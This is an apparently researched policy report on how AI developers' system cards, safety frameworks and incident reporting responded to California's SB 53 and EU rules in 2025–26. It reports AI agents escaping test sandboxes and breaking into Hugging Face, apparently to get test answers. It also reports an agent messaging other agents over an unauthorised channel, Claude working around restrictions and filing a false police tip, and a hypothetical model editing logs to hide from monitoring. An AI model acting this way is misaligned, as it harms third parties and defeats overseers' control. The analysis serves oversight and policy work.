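Google published the card about two months earlier than it had planned, since general availability did not come until June. Press criticism in early April may well have been the reason. The effect did not immediately extend to Google's next model, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it released in preview later that month without a report. Google published cards on the day of release for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August, and Gemini 3 Pro, in November. The parliamentarians cannot have prompted the Deep Think card, because they wrote four weeks after it was published.

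OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The next day OpenAI updated its framework and promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Its past examples included deep research, a research tool whose card had appeared about three weeks after launch. In May OpenAI opened a web page with safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1, which partly answered the criticism. Its main releases that year, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, had cards at launch, like most of its earlier flagship models. There is little sign that the complaints changed how OpenAI decides which models need a card.

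xAI changed more than the others. It had published no card for Grok 3, and it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public within about a week. xAI published a card on 20 August, 42 days after the release and on the same day as its final framework. Grok 4 Fast, in September, and Grok 4.1, in November, had cards from the day they came out. But xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of July, and the AI Act's duties began on 2 August, so it came under criticism and under legal duties within the same few weeks. The Code mainly requires reports to officials, which makes criticism the better explanation for a card that anyone can read.

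Google had defended itself with its definition of a release, and OpenAI with its definition of a frontier model. SB 53 makes Google's argument harder to use. A developer must publish its report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A preview open to the public would probably not qualify for that exception. Developers can still make a version of OpenAI's argument, because the law requires no report on a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer.

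Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below that line. Yet it describes publishing detailed system cards with new models as its normal practice, whatever their size, so California's law cannot be the reason for the smaller models' cards. Habit, customers and the company's reputation are more likely reasons.

### What the legal duties added to the frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and described much of it as an evolution of what it had done for years. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for both SB 53 and the European Code on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Each company kept its older policy alongside the new document. To a large extent, then, the two companies responded to the law by publishing their existing practices under a new title.

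The risks each document covers are better evidence that the law had an effect. Anthropic's compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy two months later, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They suspect that the company no longer considers these risks likely to end in catastrophe. The law's definition of catastrophic risk still includes them, and so does the compliance framework.

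OpenAI's voluntary and legal frameworks differ in a similar way. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities covered by its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its 2026 legal framework covers "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the European Code requires every signatory to assess. Google added manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, seven weeks after the European duties began, although it presented the change as a result of its own research. Legal definitions, rather than competition or cost, explain why a company would leave a risk out of its voluntary policy but include it in its legal one.

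The law has done less to make the frameworks rigorous. In December 2025, just before SB 53 applied, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a C+ for their frameworks and xAI and Meta a D+. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that all five had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, and the reviewers concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth". A company can satisfy SB 53 without any of the three. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California had to make.

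The old and new documents are also similar for a simpler reason, which is that the laws were modelled on what companies already published. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign laws, finds that state bills that mirrored industry practice passed while more demanding ones failed. Such laws will not change what companies publish much, but they can make it harder for companies to stop publishing.

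### Promises that became looser

One reason Anthropic gave for welcoming SB 53 was that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped the best-known commitment in its voluntary policy.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this promise, which most readers had taken as a commitment to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic also stopped promising security strong enough to keep governments from stealing its weights, and now recommends such security for the whole industry instead. The company kept its existing safeguards. It also began publishing a roadmap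 of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

Fear of legal liability could explain the retreat. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that expects to struggle to keep a promise has good reason to make it vaguer or withdraw it before it becomes false.

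Most of the evidence favours another explanation. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting, says in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pressing for the change for about a year, starting well before California passed the law. He blames flaws in the old policy's design. Anthropic expected that its models might soon reach a level at which that policy required protection from state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". This is more credible because it is awkward for an employee to admit about his company's safety testing.

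Companies had also been loosening their promises before anyone could fine them. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The October 2024 version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders its security had to protect against. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that month that the company might also have abandoned a 2023 promise to define its next level of safeguards before it needed the current one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Companies had been loosening their promises for at least 14 months when SB 53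 took effect, and competition explains this better than the law does.

The law may also have encouraged companies to keep two documents, a compliance framework and a voluntary policy. Anthropic must follow its compliance framework and justify any change to it, but it can revise its voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes a record of the changes, but a company's more ambitious promises are harder for the state to enforce when they are in a voluntary document. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, which Anthropic also signed, never carried a penalty.

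### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI soon faced an accusation that it had ignored its own framework. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model "High" in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious attacks, but could not rule it out.

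The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set several requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity. One was that OpenAI have safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale use of such a model inside the company. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

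OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

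OpenAI's reading makes sense as a policy, since a model that can break into computers but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research laboratory. It is less convincing as an account of what the framework said. Ten months earlier, before anyone had a stake in the question, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment, and had treated the rating as the trigger. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also said publicly that he saw no ambiguity. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, as the law provides. Instead, it explained its meaning in the system card for the model that raised the problem and left the correction for a future version of the framework.

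Its second argument depends on a measurement that OpenAI could not make well. In the same card, the company wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the requirement applied, not whether OpenAI had met it.

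No official has publicly settled the matter. A representative of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Bonta said he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). However, the case he was then pursuing concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot.

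The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan's follow-up for Fortune that month reports that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that long-range autonomy was now obvious and asked where the safeguards were. Other experts thought the models had reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this. In September Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. The summary mentions consumer protection, privacy and other state laws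 but not the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules and attributes this to the escapes of its AI agents, not to the complaint.

Nolan's two articles also differ on the status of the Preparedness Framework. In February she reported the watchdog's view that the law had made OpenAI's commitments binding, but in July she described the framework as voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI published a separate legal framework that applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework. California's power to enforce the promise to halt development may therefore depend on whether OpenAI counted that promise among the relevant parts.

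Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the law took effect that transparency alone was insufficient. The complaint supports that view in one respect, because a company that wrote a vaguer system card would have been harder to accuse. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published the High rating, the note about its wording and the weakness of its monitoring.

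### What outside reviewers could see

An outside reviewer with access to internal evidence can check a company's claims without relying on its public documents. Under the European Code, signatories are to use independent evaluators for their model tests, and Illinois will require yearly audits. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most independent evaluators have tested models through an ordinary programming interface. METR went further in its reviews of Anthropic, examining the company's reasoning as well as its models.

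In October 2025, before SB 53 applied, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which led to several revisions of both the company's report and METR's review. This is direct evidence that outside review can change a disclosure, although Anthropic had invited the reviewer.

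In March 2026, METR again saw the unredacted text of a sabotage risk report, this time for Claude Opus 4.6 and in two successive versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic removed from the public version and finds that the company generally presented its evidence clearly, with some gaps in the analysis. METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's first general risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also found that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

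That part of the report contained no redactions for METR to judge. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had based it on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, most of which it never published. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, while other readers had only Anthropic's summary. A redaction shows readers that something is missing, but without inside access they can't tell when a company has left evidence out altogether.

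Redaction became a larger problem in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

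That reason could be commercial, since Anthropic would not want its rivals to catch up, or it could be a belief that faster progress everywhere is dangerous. In February the company had named intellectual property and public safety among its possible grounds for redaction, and this case fits both. Calvin suspected that the redacted evidence included the pretraining loss that Anthropic published a month later. If so, the company's objection depended at least partly on what OpenAI had disclosed in the meantime.

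METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was impressed by the same report because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Both judgements can be right, since a company may volunteer a lot of information and still describe its most sensitive activity too cautiously.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which its policy defines as making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. It said it based this on expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. METR's findings may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic made it in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons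 not to understate a risk.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also admitted reviewers, joining Anthropic in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Reviewers had less freedom at OpenAI that summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

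Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since committed his company to hosting outside evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised them access similar to what employees have. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep control of their reports. Under their proposal, developers could still withhold secrets, but evaluators would tell readers whether each redaction affects the conclusions.

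## What developers report when something goes wrong

Companies have more reason to avoid writing incident reports than safety frameworks or system cards, because incident reports describe failures and the other documents mostly describe precautions. California and the European Union already require some incident reports, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. But OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed public reports of 2026 themselves. California's law did not require OpenAI to report even the year's best-known incident, in which its models broke into another company's systems.

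### Where incident reports go

In California, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the office is required to review only the reports from developers.

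These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The office can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 it must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. Until then there is no official count, so outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed, if any.

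In the European Union, the developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives the developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer can start with a brief report, but must update it at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Officials must protect confidential information in the reports and don't have to publish how many they receive.

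Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on journalists. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collect news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and group articles about the same event into a single incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to search the news for similar events. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up from 149 the year before.

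A developer can also publish its own account. It then decides when to do so and what to include.

| Channel | Deadline | Who can read the report | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk to life | State officials and those they share it with | None before the first yearly report, due from January 2027 |
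| EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Officials | No duty to publish one |
| AI Incident Database | None | Anyone | 233 incidents in 2024 |
| Developers' own posts | None | Anyone | No central count |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four categories:

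- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

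The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under these laws unless somebody was hurt. A government would almost certainly learn of a catastrophe with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage without a reporting law.

Only the fourth category can give officials an early warning, and only if all its conditions are met. Suppose a model doing ordinary programming work for its developer copies a password without permission, then edits its activity log to hide this. It has deceived the developer and subverted its monitoring outside any test, but the developer must still judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the model had left the log alone, the category probably would not apply, because there would have been no deception.

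Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't establish these facts without a thorough investigation, whereas the purpose of a report is to help officials find them out. The definition also fits poorly with the legislature's reason for requiring reports. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, legislators wrote that public authorities should learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks", but three of the four categories cover only risks that have already caused harm.

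### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products and confined the models to an isolated environment. Without instructions from anyone at OpenAI to do so, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test.

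Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and the next day its staff connected what they found to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the company and published a first account on 21 July.

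On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. On 29 July, it named the outside organisations helping with the investigation, including the security company CrowdStrike and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research.

The fullest account came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed.

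The summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes several admissions that were not in the first post. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission and use an unauthorised channel for messages between agents. The people in charge of responding to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May incident was. OpenAI had also not been running its reasoning-monitoring system on these tests, and it estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

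If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its disclosure was quick by California's standard. Had SB 53 applied, the company's report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the public disclosure. But if the 15 days had started when the team made its observations in late May, a report would have been due by about mid-June, several weeks before the break-in. SB 53 does not define when a company, as opposed to one of its teams, has discovered an incident, and for a large company that can matter more than the length of the deadline.

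### What prompted OpenAI to speak

OpenAI said it published early findings to help defenders of computer systems understand what models could now do. It probably also had little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from it. Once OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, it had to tell Hugging Face, which could then have named OpenAI publicly. OpenAI published a day after making the connection, and Hugging Face's announcement best explains that speed.

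KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that on 20 July OpenAI had also disclosed a different incident, in which another unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If nobody outside the company had noticed the escape, OpenAI was willing to report at least some failures unprompted. However, its staff traced the Hugging Face attack to its models on the same day, so this disclosure is weak evidence of what the company would have done if that attack had not happened.

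European law may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to tell the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. Under the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a report would have been due by 25 July. But that report could have stayed confidential, so the duty alone does not explain the public disclosure. At most, it made secrecy less valuable, because officials would find out anyway.

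Herbosch also warns that future incidents may not be reportable in Europe. One possible difficulty is that the AI Act regulates models on the European market, so a break-in by an internal model alone could be harder to fit under the Act. The July incident involved an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

Outside pressure may have had more influence on what OpenAI published later. Three days after the first post, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI replied on 25 July that its review was under way, and the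 two updates followed within four days. OpenAI had promised more information from the start, so the pressure probably affected the timing and detail of the later accounts more than the decision to publish them.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar escapes within days, The Next Web reports. KQED had just written that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such failures publicly, so this was a change for Meta. Meta may have searched its records because of the news, or it may have known already and decided that staying silent had become riskier. In both cases, the attention to OpenAI is a more likely cause than California's law, which did not cover these incidents either.

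### Why California did not treat it as reportable

State officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Commentators have attributed this to the definition of an incident or to the size of the models.

Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only under the deception category. When Arnold and Llerena applied that category's conditions in July, they found it uncertain whether each was met. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not clear that they had tried to hide this.

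The exception for evaluations is also disputed. KQED reads it as covering the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that it may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skills in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which exempts only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior".

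They considered the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, since a break-in with no injuries and limited costs is far less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people. The case that the incident met this requirement looks stronger than it did in July, because in its August account OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. A regulator could cite that account as evidence of increased risk, although OpenAI published it five weeks after its first post.

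Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has given the other explanation, that the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and reporting is optional below that threshold. OpenAI described the main model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol but did not give the training compute of either, so outsiders can't check. McCandlish works for a competitor and may not know OpenAI's figures.

California's own review does not settle the question. Newsom ordered it in September, along with new safety rules for state agencies, and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. The Governor of California announced the results on 18 November. The main recommendations are that the state should:

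- set baseline standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- require companies to have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

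These recommendations fit both explanations. Wider incident reporting would address the narrow definition, and standards for all companies could cover models below 10^26 operations. The narrow definition is still the better-supported explanation, because it could have excluded the incident whatever the models' size, and because this explanation does not depend on a figure that OpenAI has not published.

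Legislators would need to change both the compute threshold and the four categories. If they only lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, a similar break-in would still be hard to classify. Widening only the categories would let a developer avoid reporting by showing that the model had used 9 × 10^25 operations. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

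### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several less serious incidents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

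In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Anthropic's report is better evidence than OpenAI's that a developer will sometimes disclose a failure that outsiders would not have found. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, so OpenAI could expect the truth to come out, whereas the Philadelphia police would probably never have learned that an AI model had written a message in their spam. But Anthropic published its report eleven weeks after OpenAI's first post, when officials and journalists were already asking about such incidents, and it might not have looked as hard for them without that attention.

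The delay that the police criticised also combines the time taken to discover the incident with the time taken to report it. A reporting deadline shortens only the second. If a company took seven weeks to find a false tip and another week to report it, a 72-hour deadline would save four days. Shortening the seven weeks would take better monitoring, which none of the reporting deadlines requires.

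### The incentives for and against reporting

OpenAI's experience gives other developers a reason to stay quiet. By 7 August the incident had become a public-relations crisis that was costing the company millions, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident under the state's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53 (*‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it, and he is seeking penalties and court-ordered changes. He also said OpenAI had not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

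The suit is over the break-in, not the disclosure, and publishing a report shouldn't let a company escape liability. But OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings and inactive monitoring may help the state's lawyers, who would have had less material to use if the company had published only a few paragraphs. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. KQED adds that other developers' silence doesn't mean they have had no incidents.

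Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million, and that hiding it costs $100 million if outsiders find out and nothing if they don't. A company that cared only about money would hide the incident whenever the chance of discovery was below 10 per cent. With Hugging Face already investigating, the chance was far higher than that, so OpenAI's disclosure made sense on financial grounds alone. Anthropic must have had some other reason to disclose the false tip in Philadelphia, such as its reputation for openness or concern for the people affected, because the chance of discovery there was close to zero.

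Whistleblowers make incidents more likely to be discovered, and SB 53 protects some of them. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that its enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. These are a weak basis for enforcement when an incident happens inside a company and the victim doesn't notice it.

Disclosure can also have commercial benefits. The Next Web cites the journalist Pranav Dixit's cynical interpretation of OpenAI's conduct, that the company gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This might encourage developers to report failures that make a model look powerful, such as getting past its developer's security, more readily than failures that make it look unreliable, such as sending a false tip to the police.

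Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to do fewer of them or make them less rigorous. California's law could create this incentive because it requires regular summaries of companies' internal-use assessments but does not specify how thorough the assessments should be. A company that examines its internal models every week will have more problems to report than one that examines them twice a year.

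Monitoring creates the same difficulty, because the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. A company that does not monitor its test environments will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

Most proposals would first widen the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI asked California in August to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also include unexpected events that reveal failures of safety and security, or advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattack.

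The proposals would treat the incidents of 2026 differently:

| Incident | Current state definition | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Arguably not reportable | Reportable, if the models count as frontier models | Reportable |
| An OpenAI model escapes a test environment and posts to GitHub | Probably not | Probably not | Reportable |
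| Claude sends a false tip to the police | Not reportable | Not reportable | Possibly, as a safety failure |

OpenAI's version would cover an incident like its own but leave out most of the smaller failures that might precede one. It would probably not have covered the disallowed internet access that OpenAI's team saw in May unless the agents had also threatened another organisation's data.

A wider definition would mean more work for companies and officials. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and the model tries to get around a restriction in one of every 100,000. That would be ten cases a day, or about 3,650 a year, from one company. Officials would need enough technical staff to find the few that matter. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the choices California has to make as it implements SB 53, including how to sort incoming information about incidents.

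Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden by letting companies report less serious incidents together at regular intervals and file only a brief notice during an emergency, with the full report to follow. The European Code already uses this kind of staged reporting. However, officials who receive a quarterly summary may learn of a warning sign only after the more serious incident it preceded.

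The two authors also want reports to contain more detail. From the short statement California requires, officials would not have learned how hard it was for the models to escape, whether OpenAI had seen earlier signs, or how long it took to respond. Legislators could give an agency the power to write more detailed rules and investigate serious cases. Companies would then worry more about trade secrets, and a detailed description of an attack could help someone repeat it. Strict confidentiality reduces both risks, but it excludes the outside experts who asked many of the most useful questions about the July incident.

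Confidentiality can even keep information from officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict how agencies may share what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use. In Illinois, they say, important findings could stay within a state agency, even though the federal government is usually better placed to handle national security threats.

Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit some reports anonymously or in aggregate, to reduce the penalty for honesty. Aviation has a stronger version of this protection. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The regulator waives some penalties to get information it would otherwise not receive. A similar rule for AI developers would need tight limits, because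 a large company could use a prompt report to escape penalties for months of negligence.

Minimum standards for monitoring and risk assessment would address developers' incentive not to look for problems. If every developer had to monitor its test environments, none could file fewer reports by not monitoring. Monitoring would take more computing power and staff time than reporting alone, and someone independent would have to check that it works. California's November recommendations on testing and verification would be a step towards such a system.

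### Why incident counts are hard to interpret

The number of incident reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many the company or its victims notice, and how many of those somebody reports:

reports = incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose one company has 100 incidents in a year, detects 80 per cent of them and reports half of those, so it files 40 reports. Another has 400 incidents, detects 10 per cent and reports a quarter of those, so it files 10. Judging by the reports, the first company appears to have four times as many incidents as the second, when it has a quarter as many.

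Public attention can change the last two factors quickly. When Anthropic and Meta disclosed their escapes soon after OpenAI did, the number of known incidents rose, but some had probably happened earlier. The rise from 149 to 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database between 2023 and 2024 is similarly ambiguous. More people were using AI, which would increase the number of failures, and more journalists were writing about it, which would increase the share that reached the database.

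Official counts will have different problems. California's first yearly report could contain very few incidents, or none, because the definition excludes nearly everything short of death or injury. Yet the governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, so adding the three states' totals would count it three times.

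If legislators widen the definition of a reportable incident, the number of reports should rise even if AI systems become safer. Researchers could avoid some of this confusion by counting incidents of one fixed type per million agent tasks and having independent evaluators apply the same monitoring at every company. Differences in incident rates between companies would then depend more on the models and less on how closely each company monitors them.

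## Whether, where and to whom models are released

Most AI laws and most public criticism still concern models that outsiders can use, although OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Scrutiny has clearly changed when, where and to whom developers release models, in at least one case each, but its effect on open weights is harder to find. The pressure came mainly from scientists, from privacy and competition regulators and, in 2026, from the US Commerce Department, and seldom from AI laws.

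### Delaying and withdrawing a model

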